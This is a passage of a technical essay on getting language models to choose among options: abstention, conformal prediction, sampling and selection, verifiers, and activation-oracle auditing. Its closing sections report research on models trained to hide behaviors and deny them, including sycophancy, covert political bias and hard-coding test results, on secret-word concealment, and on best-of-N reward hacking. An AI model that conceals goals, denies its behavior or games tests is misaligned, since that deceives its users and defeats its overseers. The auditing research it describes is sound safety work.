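*Wait, that's not an option*, an early test from 2024, used questions with only two options and found that larger models were better at refusing to choose when both were wrong. In the pooled lists, by contrast, seven of the eight open models, ranging from 7 to 120 billion parameters, answered at least 87% of the unanswerable questions. The subject also matters, as Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of wrong picks rose from 17% on the reading questions to 54% on medical questions with images.

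The wording of the option for "no right answer" makes some difference. In tests by Tam and colleagues, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters correctly chose this option 32.3% of the time when it was worded "None of the above", but only 13.4% of the time when it was worded "Answer not found". It may also help to offer two such options, one for when the record lacks the necessary information, so that someone can ask the clinician, and one for when the list lacks the right code, so that the program can search again. If the program uses a mask, the mask has to allow both options.

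Training can make a model better at rejecting lists that lack the right answer, but the model may also start rejecting lists that contain it. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of good and bad responses, some of them to questions whose right answer was "None of the above". Its score on such questions rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. On questions where "None of the above" was a wrong option, its score fell from 64.1% to 54.7%.

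Sometimes a better remedy is to add a category that describes what the input really is. The evidence for this is an anecdote from a programmer who sent Gemini 2.5 Pro every file in a codebase and asked for the API definitions, which specify the requests a program accepts. The model also listed files that only tested or called an API, and stricter instructions didn't stop it. The programmer then added a field in which the model had to label each result as a test, API usage, an API definition, documentation or something else. Keeping only the results labeled as API definitions gave the programmer exactly the right files.

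Nobody measured the effect or repeated it on other code, but the idea is easy to try. In medical coding, a model could label each phrase as a current diagnosis, a past illness, a relative's illness or a suspected illness that the doctor wants to rule out. The program would then keep only the current diagnoses. For "mother had diabetes", the model could choose an accurate label instead of having to decide between a diabetes code and nothing.

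### Thresholds and stated penalties

A program can also decline for the model whenever its confidence is too low. The right threshold depends on the cost of errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining earns 0. With confidence c, answering has an expected score of

c × 1 − (1 − c) × λ

This is at least zero when c ≥ λ / (1 + λ). The threshold is 50% if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, and about 95% if the penalty is 20 times the reward.

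Stating the penalty in the prompt and letting the model decide whether to answer would be simpler but hardly works. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 points and also asked models for their confidence. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, even when instructed to base the decision on their own confidence.

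Kim and Jung also found that changing the penalty between 0.5, 1 and 2 points moved the rate of wrong picks by at most 1.5 percentage points for any of the six models they tried. This is limited evidence that the size of the penalty doesn't matter, because all three penalties were small compared with the 4 points for a right answer. A model only had to be more than 11%, 20% or 33% sure of an option for picking it to raise its expected score, so a model that was 40% sure should have picked it under all three penalties. Adding an instruction to abstain if no option was valid had a much larger effect. On questions that Gemini 3 Flash had reliably solved, the instruction reduced the rate of wrong picks from 31.2% with the penalty alone to 9.1%.

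Applying the threshold outside the model helps somewhat. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Wang and colleagues used each model's stated confidence to decide whether its answer should count. For penalties of 10 or more, and after scaling for the size of the penalty, GPT-5 mini's average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, which is still worse than the 0 it would have scored by declining every question. The models were overconfident. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, with a calibration error of about 0.50.

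A builder who can train the model can also penalize wrong answers during training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also reports that leading models ignore penalties in the prompt, and describes training with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong one. Different values of λ produced models with different degrees of caution. Models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model that had to adapt to several.

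### Keeping several options and asking a person

Conformal prediction sets the threshold by checking past cases, so it doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system that lets a robot ask a person when an instruction is unclear. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, the robot should ask which one.

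In KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible actions, labeled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". KnowNo uses the model's probabilities for the five letters as scores.

1. The builder collects N past cases and has a person mark the right option in each.
2. For each case, the program computes 1 minus the score of the right option. A large result means that the model gave the right option little probability.
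3. The builder chooses an acceptable failure rate ε. The program sorts the N results from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. This number is q.
4. In a new case, the program keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

For example, suppose the right options in nine past cases had scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10, and the acceptable failure rate is 20%. The position is (9 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 8, so q is the eighth smallest value of 1 minus the score, which is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The program therefore keeps options with a score of at least 0.30.

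When the robot receives the instruction about the bowl, the plastic bowl scores 0.52, the metal bowl 0.36, two other actions 0.07 and 0.03, and "an option not listed here" 0.02. Both bowls reach the 0.30 threshold, so the robot asks. If the plastic bowl had scored 0.81 and nothing else had reached 0.30, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

If the new case is of the same kind as the nine old ones, the score of its right option is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with theirs. The program drops the right option only if its score is in one of the two lowest places, which happens 20% of the time, so it keeps the right option 80% of the time. This holds however poorly the model scores the options, but with worse scoring the program keeps more options and the robot asks more often.

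The experiments confirm both points. In one task, a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps, with a target success rate of 75%. It chose the right plan in 76% of trials, compared with 41% when it never asked for help. It asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, GPT-3.5 was strongly biased toward the answer letters D and E. It still met the target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the better model.

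### What the guarantee assumes

The 80% is an average over possible sets of past cases, so a particular set of nine could easily give a threshold that does worse. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a slightly stricter threshold, so that the target rate holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. The 80% is also an average over all kinds of cases. A coding system could keep the right code for 95% of common diseases and 30% of rare ones and still meet its overall target.

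The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same source as the old ones. A threshold set in September may fail in October, when a new edition of the code list takes effect. An auditor looking for a hidden behavior nobody has seen before has no past cases to calibrate on. The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly when asked, and it covers only the choice of action. In the kitchen, the robot chose correctly 87% of the time but completed 76% of the tasks.

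KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the right answer is on the list, which is easy to overlook. The guarantee still holds when the right action is missing, because the list includes option E, which is the right answer when none of the proposed actions is. The person can then supply the action that the model didn't propose. For this to work in practice, the past cases should include some where E was correct.

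Without such an option, the guarantee is weaker. Xie, Zhou and colleagues proved in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) that if the program can choose only from the labels in its past data, the share of cases in which it keeps the right label can fall below the target by as much as the probability that the right label is new. In one of their examples, half of all new cases have a label that isn't in the data, so a program with a target of 90% keeps the right label in at most 50% of cases. The same limit applies to shortlists. The ten-code lists of Kopanichuk and colleagues contained the right code in about 93% of cases, so no threshold could have reached 95%.

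Xie and colleagues add a "joker", a symbol that stands for every label not seen so far. They use a statistical test to determine when the program should include it, and reserve part of the permitted failure rate for errors in that test. The method is related to the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a new species. The simplest form of the estimate divides the number of labels that occur exactly once by the number of cases. If 60 codes occur exactly once in 2,000 past diagnoses, the chance that the next diagnosis needs a new code is about 60 / 2,000, or 3%.

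A builder can make this estimate in a few minutes, but its accuracy depends on how people labeled the past cases. If clerks had to choose from a fixed menu, they will have filed the missing diseases under the nearest available code, and the estimate will be too low.

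## Tasks with no ready-made list: generating candidates, then choosing

Nobody can list in advance all the possible answers to a question like "Why does this program crash?" A model can still choose from options if it writes them itself first, as the robot's model does in KnowNo. The builder then has no official list to check the options against, and the model can choose a correct answer only if it included one.

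### From four samples to one answer

In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (2023), Ren (not the Ren of KnowNo), Zhao and colleagues developed an early version of this method for ordinary questions. In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler repeated it with newer models and published GPT-4.1's probabilities for one question, "What U.S. state produces the most peaches?" A builder could list the fifty states for this question, but the steps are the same when no list exists.

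1. The model answers the question four times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. Three answers name California, in different words, and one names Georgia.
2. The program removes duplicates. The three California answers differ in wording, so all four stay.
3. The program labels the answers A to D and adds E, "None of the above". The model gives A, a California answer, a probability of about 0.90, and E about 0.001. The program picks A.
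4. In a separate prompt, the program shows the model only the question and answer A, and asks whether the answer is good. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99.
5. The program subtracts the probability of E from the probability of "Yes", which leaves 0.989. If this is above a threshold that the builder has set, the user sees the answer. Otherwise the program replies "I don't know".

With a threshold of 0.6, the program would have abstained even if all four samples had named Georgia, because the model gave that answer only 0.42 when asked about it separately.

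The program uses a yes/no question about one answer because the three California answers can split the probability, like the words for a car in the garage example.

Ren and colleagues also tried asking for several different answers in one prompt, but those answers were worse than separate samples.

### How well the scores separate right from wrong

Ren and colleagues tested the method with PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, on TruthfulQA's 817 questions, which invite common misconceptions. They compared ways of choosing among the four samples and of scoring the chosen answer. The last column gives the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

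| Method | Accuracy | Right answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable text, adjusted for length | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Choose a letter, use its probability as the score | 58.3% | 53.2% |
| Choose a letter, use a low probability of "None of the above" as the score | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| Ask yes/no about every answer | 59.1% | 73.8% |
| Choose a letter, then combine the yes/no score with "None of the above" | 58.1% | 75.3% |

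Choosing a letter gave more right answers than picking the answer with the most probable text, but the letter's probability hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Asking the model about each answer separately did about as well as the full procedure, so comparing the answers side by side added little here.

The results were weaker elsewhere. With GPT-3, choosing a letter raised accuracy from 67.2% to 72.2%, but no score the researchers could compute reached 52% in the last column. For summaries of Reddit posts, the best score was 55.2%. Part of that result may be noise, because the model that graded the summaries agreed with people only 71% of the time.

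Kapikiran and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and four open models on three sets of questions. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 got 65% right with a single answer and 74% when it chose among four sampled answers. Most of this gain was possible without asking the model to choose, since picking the most probable of the four texts gave 72%. The methods that used four samples gave worse confidence scores, which separated right from wrong answers at most 65% of the time, compared with 71% for a yes/no question about the single answer.

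Adding "None of the above" improved the separation in 26 of 30 comparisons, by my count from the full results, but no method was best for every model. GPT-OSS-120B graded all the answers, including its own, which may distort its results.

A threshold picked by trial and error doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. In *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) developed a way to set one that limits the share of wrong answers among those the model gives. Because a right answer can be worded in many ways, they judge correctness by textual entailment, or whether one text follows from another.

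### Revising an answer in several rounds

Instead of drawing new samples, a program can ask the model to review its previous answer and try again. Rahmani and colleagues tested this method in free generation and multiple choice, with six models and up to five rounds of revision. They used DisambiguationQA, which asks whom a pronoun refers to, and TinyTruthfulQA, a small subset of TruthfulQA. The table shows the six models' average published accuracy with the simplest prompt.

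| Test and format | First answer | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisambiguationQA, free | 21.3% | 22.2% | 23.3% | 21.7% |
| DisambiguationQA, multiple choice | 36.5% | 35.3% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| TinyTruthfulQA, free | 73.3% | 71.6% | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| TinyTruthfulQA, multiple choice | 57.5% | 59.5% | 61.2% | 61.9% |

The rows for free answers and multiple choice aren't directly comparable, because another model graded the free answers while a program matched the letters.

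Rahmani and colleagues describe free generation as improving quickly at first and then drifting away from the question, but these averages show only a small early gain on one test and none on the other. Each test has only about a hundred questions, so changes of a point or two mean little.

Many individual answers changed in ways the averages don't show. When the models wrote freely, they often corrected misconceptions or pronouns they had misread in the first rounds, but in later rounds they increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. With multiple choice, they rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse.

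For example, one question was which church all Mexicans belong to. Without options, Llama 3.1 8B first wrote "The Roman Catholic Church", then withdrew this in the first revision and ended with "None". With options, it switched from one wrong answer to another, that 95% of Mexicans are Catholics. It kept this second answer for four rounds before choosing the right option in the fifth.

One or two rounds seem enough for models like these six, but none of them is recent, and newer reasoning models may revise better. Rahmani and colleagues suggest using free generation to explore possible answers and a restricted choice to settle on one.

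### Letting a search write the options

A conventional program can also generate the options. In *Don't Generate, Discriminate*, Gu, Deng and Su (2022) had a search program propose database queries and used a language model only to rank them. Their system, Pangu, answers questions from Freebase, a database with 45 million entries and 3 billion facts. Freebase is too large for the program to list every possible query, so it builds queries in steps.

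One test question is "neil leslie diamond composed what tv song?" The program starts from the database entry for Neil Diamond and lists every valid query that follows one link from it. The model scores each query against the question and gives "works composed by Neil Diamond" the highest score. The program runs that query, finds what the results link to, and lists the valid ways to extend the query. The model now scores "TV songs composed by Neil Diamond" highest. The search stops when none of the longer queries scores higher than the current one.

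Every option is a query that the database can run, so Pangu can't produce a link or category that doesn't exist there. A mask can guarantee this too. Gu and colleagues compared Pangu with ArcaneQA, which uses constrained decoding. ArcaneQA answered the same question with a valid query for recordings of Neil Diamond's compositions. Pangu compares whole queries at each step, but ArcaneQA had to choose each token before the query was complete, much as the masked model in the earlier example was committed to AB once it had written A.

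With the same small language model, BERT-base, Pangu scored an F1 of 79.9 on the GrailQA test and ArcaneQA scored 73.7. The gap was larger in subject areas missing from the training data, at 76.1 to 66.0, but ArcaneQA did slightly better on familiar kinds of questions. Pangu may have had better information about which entries a question mentions, but it also scored higher in a smaller test where both systems were given the right entries.

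Pangu takes about twice as long as ArcaneQA because the model has to score every candidate. Its main weakness is coverage. In a sample of 200 errors by the best version, 62% occurred because the program failed to identify an entry named in the question. The search then started in the wrong place, and ranking the candidates couldn't fix that.

### More samples, same mistake

When the model writes its own options, more samples raise coverage. If each sample is right with probability p, and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of n is right is

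coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3, ten samples give 97% coverage, but the program still has to find the right answer among them. The simplest method is to take the most common answer, which fails if the model gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.4. As the number of samples grows, that wrong answer becomes almost certain to be the most common, even though the samples almost certainly include a right one.

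*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measured the gap between generating a right answer and choosing it, using published samples from older models. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 500 competition math problems 256 times each. At least one answer was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%. The accuracy of the most common answer stopped improving after about 64 samples. On easier school math problems, with 10,000 samples from a larger Llama model, the figures were 100% and 87%.

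Voting also fails when the candidates rarely match. *GRACE* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about tables of data, and in 64% of its decisions no two candidates agreed. A correct candidate was available in 77.6% of decisions. Random choice picked a correct one 62.9% of the time, voting 63.1%, and the system's own selector 66.9%. The selector could also reject all the candidates and start again, but it sometimes did so when one of them was correct.

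Samples from one model share its misconceptions, so agreement between them is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers per problem from two Qwen3 models, with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on GPQA-Diamond, the chance of a match rose from 61% to 74%. Each question there has three wrong options, so random errors would match only a third of the time.

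Reasoning also made errors less frequent, so voting was about as useful overall. Weighting the votes by the models' confidence didn't help. Across 280 combinations of method, model and test, Althoubi found none that reliably beat a simple majority vote.

A different model can choose among the candidates, but it may make the same errors as the model that generated them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. A builder who wants an independent selector should therefore measure how often it accepts the first model's wrong answers, as well as its overall accuracy.

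### Too many candidates for an imperfect scorer

Many systems score every candidate and return the one that scores highest, a method called best-of-N. The score often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. If the scorer gives some bad answers high scores, drawing more candidates makes it more likely that they include one of those answers.

Suppose one sample in 100 is a wrong answer that the scorer always rates highest, perhaps because it sounds unusually confident. With four samples, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. With 100 samples it is 63%, so the system returns a wrong answer most of the time even though the scorer hasn't changed.

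Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the expected quality of the winner as

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

Here u is the rank of an answer's score among all the answers the model might give, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the true average quality of answers at that rank. The factor N × u^(N−1) gives more weight to the highest ranks as N grows. With 64 samples, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time. A scorer can therefore do well on an ordinary test, which averages over all ranks, and still fail among the high-ranked answers that best-of-N tends to select. More samples can lower quality only if Q(u) falls somewhere as u rises.

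In practice this seems less common than the theory might suggest. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per question, and found few such failures, all in code generation. They also caused one deliberately by hiding the math questions from a reward model, so that it scored the answers alone. Accuracy then peaked at four samples and was six percentage points lower at 256. With the questions included, accuracy showed no statistically significant drop.

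Results with robots are also mixed. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used an imperfect scorer to choose among candidate robot actions. In one group of tasks involving human safety, which the researchers picked because it showed a strong effect, going from 30 candidates to 75 lowered the rate of safe completion from 82% to 70%. Across all 60 cases, going from one candidate to 75 raised the rate from 43.8% to 47.0%, though a perfect scorer would have reached 49.8%.

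*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that combining several scorers reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Drawing fewer samples is simpler. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports that stopping early limits the loss on datasets where more samples would lower accuracy, but doesn't improve accuracy on datasets where more samples would still raise it. A builder can find a sensible limit by plotting accuracy against the number of samples on labeled cases.

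### Checks that don't rely on a model's opinion

A program can sometimes test a candidate directly, by running code, checking a proof or comparing a result with a measurement. If the test is reliable, the system can use every right answer the model produces, and extra samples keep helping. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared a perfect checker with deliberately damaged ones, using a small model that answered each school math problem 32 times.

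| How the program chose among 32 answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection | 20.9% |
| Most common answer | 45.5% |
| Perfect checker | 77.2% |
| Checker with 10% of its verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Checker with 30% of its verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| Checker that looks only at the answer's format | 21.3% |

With the perfect checker, accuracy equaled coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples. A checker that is right 90% of the time scored 24 points lower, because wrong answers often far outnumber right ones. If two of 32 answers are right, this checker accepts on average 1.8 right answers and 3 wrong ones. A random pick from the accepted answers is then right only about 38% of the time.

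Replacing a strict checker with a model trained to imitate it can erase the checker's advantage over voting. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) reports on questions about cause and effect, where a program checked answers by formal rules. Choosing answers with the program beat voting by 7.7 percentage points with two samples and by 25.4 with 32. A model trained on the program's scores chose no better than voting, and more samples didn't help.

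Running code is only as good a check as the tests, which someone has to write. In *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had nine models write ten candidates for each of 156 tasks in Verilog, a language for designing circuits. A single answer was right 54.0% of the time on average, and at least one of the ten was right 71.3% of the time. Choosing among the ten with tests written by the same model raised accuracy only to 54.7%, while tests written by GPT-5 raised it to 59.2%.

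Language models that judged the code by reading it sometimes accepted one design and rejected another that behaved identically in every test. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped the candidates by behavior and gave each group one score, which combined its test results with a language model's judgment. They hid the test results from the model because showing them made it follow the tests too closely. The method raised accuracy to 65.1%.

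GPT-5, the strongest model, gained nothing on these tasks. It got 85.9% right with a single answer, 84.0% with the combined method, and 78.2% when it used its own tests to choose a candidate. Its single answer used the most probable token at each step, while the ten candidates were sampled randomly and may have been worse on average. A builder should therefore compare the whole procedure with the model's best single answer, not a random sample.

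## Auditing a model with closed questions

A builder can test a coding system on cases with known codes, but an auditor who examines a language model for hidden goals or unwanted habits usually has no cases with known answers and can't rely on the model to report those goals or habits. Auditors therefore look inside the model or watch what it does in many situations. Closed questions can make the results of both methods easier to interpret, but only if the auditor can include the correct answer among the options.

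### Questions about activations

As a language model processes text, each layer passes a vector for every token to the next layer. These vectors, called activations, can contain information that never appears in the model's output. An activation oracle is a second language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe how this works. The oracle's prompt consists of some placeholder tokens followed by a question. At each placeholder, an early layer of the oracle has its own vector h. The program takes a vector v from the model under examination, the target model, rescales it to the length of h, and adds it:

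h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

The oracle then writes its answer as usual. It learns to do this from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a developer gave the target model, yes/no questions such as whether a film review is positive, and requests for the words just before or after the activations.

None of the oracles' training examples came from a model with a secret, but the oracles could sometimes find one anyway. In one test, the target models hinted at a secret word without writing it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals.

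But free-text answers are hard to use. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) collected 77 answers about models working on math, physics and logic problems, and 49.4% were too vague to be useful. When they pressed an oracle to be specific, it often confidently made things up. When asked to predict the result of an arithmetic problem, it kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, even when the right answer was 138 or −8369.

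A correct answer can also mislead. Much of an oracle's training consists of predicting nearby words, so it can reconstruct the text around the activations and answer from that, which an auditor could do by reading the text. It may also answer from facts it learned in training.

Multiple choice looked more promising when an oracle was asked why a reasoning model had written "Wait" and changed course. When the oracle had to explain the reason in its own words, only about 10% of its answers were correct and specific. When it chose from four explanations, it was right 66% of the time. An ordinary language model that saw only the text at that point, which could be as little as a full stop and "Wait", chose correctly 47% of the time.

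That test had 15 questions, so the gap is about three answers. The 47% is also suspiciously high, since guessing among four options gives 25% and the word "Wait" gives almost no information about the reason. A language model wrote the options, and they probably made some answers easy to guess, both for the oracle and for the model without activations.

A closed question also doesn't help if the oracle can't read the relevant information. In another test, the target model worked on problems that were either complete or missing a necessary number. Jakkli and colleagues chose neutral phrases that the model wrote for both kinds of problem, such as "No, because it's a", and asked the oracle to tell from the activations whether information was missing. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions of the problem in 53 of 54 cases.

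A yes/no answer can hide information that the oracle has. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that some oracles answer "No" to almost everything. On a test of whether a model was telling a user what the user wanted to hear, one oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability for a random positive case than for a random negative one 83% of the time. An auditor could have used this difference by changing how high the probability of "Yes" had to be to count as a yes.

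Bauer and colleagues think this largely explains why Jakkli and colleagues got near-chance results on such tasks. It can't explain everything, because Jakkli and colleagues got only 60% on a similar task with the same threshold-free measure. They used 20 examples and a larger target model, so the two results may differ because the conditions did.

### Twenty secret words

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) ran the largest test of closed questions for oracles, again using the secret words. They tested four oracles on 20 words, with a separate target model for each word. They sent each target 100 different messages, such as "Hint me", and asked each oracle three differently worded questions about the resulting activations, which gave 20 × 100 × 3 = 6,000 samples for each method and oracle.

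In free generation, the program took the first of the 20 words to appear in the oracle's answer, and counted the answer as wrong if it contained none of them. For the forced choice, it computed the probability that the oracle would write each of the 20 words, divided these probabilities by their total, and took the word with the highest.

| Oracle | Accuracy, writing freely | Accuracy, choosing from 20 | Wrong free answers with none of the 20 words | Share of those that choosing gets right |
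|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 98% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 100% | 39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 100% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 100% | 32% |

The last two columns show where the improvement comes from. When the oracles wrote freely and were wrong, they wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, and almost never another secret word. The list removes these generic answers, which took probability away from the secret word, as "car" did from "automobile" in the garage example. Guessing among 20 words would recover only 5% of the failures, so the oracles had information that their written answers didn't show.

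Forced choice can also turn right answers into wrong ones, which overall accuracy doesn't show. For Gemma-3-27B, it corrected 32% of the 56.7% of answers that were wrong, which should have raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points. Accuracy rose by only about 12, so about 6% of the samples must have gone from right to wrong. The same calculation shows almost no such loss for the other three oracles.

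The probabilities from the forced choice helped show which answers to trust. A random right answer had a higher probability than a random wrong one 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the oracle. For answers the oracle wrote freely, the figure was 67% to 91%. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number did not help. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" nearly every time, and Qwen3.6-27B gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong.

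If an auditor keeps only the most confident half of the forced choices, at least 90% of them are right with every oracle. The other half is much less accurate. Qwen3.6-27B was right in 53.3% of all samples, and the confident half accounts for at least 45 of those percentage points. The other half contributes at most 8.3 points, so no more than about 17% of its answers were right.

All of this depends on the list containing the secret word, which it always did in this experiment. The forced choice always returns one of the 20 words, and their probabilities would add up to 1 even if the secret word were missing. A variant used shorter lists of 2, 5 or 10 words, but it also left out the target models whose secret words had been removed, so the right answer was still always on the list. The experiment therefore doesn't show how confident an oracle would be in a wrong word if the secret word were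 missing.

Torrielli and colleagues could find out how the oracles would score a list without the secret word, and they wouldn't need to run the oracles again if they kept the score of every word. For each sample, they would delete the secret word's score and divide each of the other 19 scores by their sum. If the highest resulting probability were usually low, an auditor could treat a low top probability as a sign that the list is incomplete.

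An auditor without a list of options could sample several answers from the oracle and then score them, as in the previous section, but the published results suggest that this would often fail. With 20 samples per question, at least one answer named the secret word in only 36% to 56% of cases, depending on the oracle. This is lower than the forced-choice accuracy for every oracle except Gemma-3-27B, where the two are about equal.

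Agreement between samples is still a useful measure of confidence when there is no list. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept only the answers on which at least eight samples agreed. This raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the auditor got an answer in only 19.4% of cases. With a list, the oracles in the larger test were about as reliable on half of the cases, though the two studies used different oracles.

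### How much guessing can explain

The wording of a question can also supply the list of options. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a puzzle in which someone 100 meters from a car wash wants a clean car and asks whether to walk or drive there. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 attempts.

Jo then tested whether an oracle could read the recommendation from the model's activations. To check the method, Jo first gave the oracle activations from the point where the model was writing its recommendation, which certainly contained the answer. In 16 attempts where the model recommended walking, the oracle's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded.

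| Question to the oracle | Right answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 |

Some of the 11 right answers could be luck. Flipping a coin for each attempt would give 8 on average, and 11 or more about 10% of the time. But when Jo asked the oracle the same question about activations from unrelated texts, such as recipes and computer code, it answered "drive" 19 times and "walk" 4 times. At that rate, it would have answered "walk" in only about 3 of the 16 attempts, so its default answer doesn't explain the result.

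This comparison doesn't exclude another explanation. The oracle is a version of Qwen3-8B, which almost always recommends walking. If the oracle could tell from the activations that the text was about a car wash 100 meters away, it might have answered "walk" because that is its own answer to the puzzle. The attempts in which the target model recommended driving are a better test, and the oracle answered "drive" in only 3 of those 6. Jo regards these six as uninformative because "drive" is the oracle's default. They are too few to be conclusive, but they give no reason to think that the oracle was distinguishing one recommendation from the other.

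The experiment does show that a failed open question is weak evidence that the activations lack the answer. The first wording may have done so badly because the oracle was trained on yes/no questions but probably not on open questions about a future answer. Jo recommends checking every wording on a case where the answer is known to be present. Cases with the same subject but the opposite answer are just as necessary, because without them an oracle that always answers "walk" would pass.

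A good score on closed questions also doesn't make an oracle's longer explanations trustworthy. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, studied natural language autoencoders, related models that write short descriptions of activations without being given a question. A second model, given only these descriptions, answered closed questions about the original text. It correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about things like topic and sentiment, and picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

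Yet more than three quarters of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the original text. For a sentence about the real name of the singer Jonn Hart, one description correctly identified the topic as someone's real name but gave three different invented names. The original text is an imperfect standard because activations may contain thoughts that it doesn't mention, but that probably doesn't explain the invented names. An auditor can use such a description to learn the subject of a text, but needs another method to find the name.

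### When the auditor doesn't know what to look for

Secret words make a convenient test because everyone knows that the answer is a word. The auditor of a new model may not know whether it has a hidden behavior, let alone what kind. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* to test this harder task. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and to deny it when asked. The behaviors include agreeing with users who are wrong, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and becoming more and more cheerful as a conversation goes on.

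The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target model and, in most versions of the test, use one additional tool. It then wrote ten guesses in its own words, and another model judged whether any of them described the hidden behavior. The agent repeated the audit 16 times for each target and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a separate model to write the openings of many texts, which the target model then continues as plain documents, outside the usual chat format. This can reveal things that the target has learned to hide in conversation.

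The 58.0% averages over very different results. The tool succeeded in 83% to 87% of audits on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The average works out to about 31% for models that had learned from example conversations. No tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Nobody knows which of these models a real model with a hidden goal would resemble.

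These percentages also measure only how often one of the agent's ten guesses was right, so the auditor still has to work out which guess to believe. If the agent had a list of the 14 behaviors, ten guesses would be far too many, because ten picked at random would include the right one 71% of the time (10/14). A closed version of this test would have to allow only one choice, which would have a 7% chance of being right at random. Sheshadri and colleagues report no such version.

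The case for giving the auditor a list of possible behaviors is that the agent often saw the evidence and didn't recognize it. Some target models wrote programs that passed a set of tests by storing the expected results instead of solving the problem. One tool linked the model's activations to the input and output format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another target became more cheerful over time. The agent read summaries that described its rising enthusiasm, but concluded that the model was flattering the user. An auditor with "becomes more cheerful over time" on a list would probably have matched the summaries to it.

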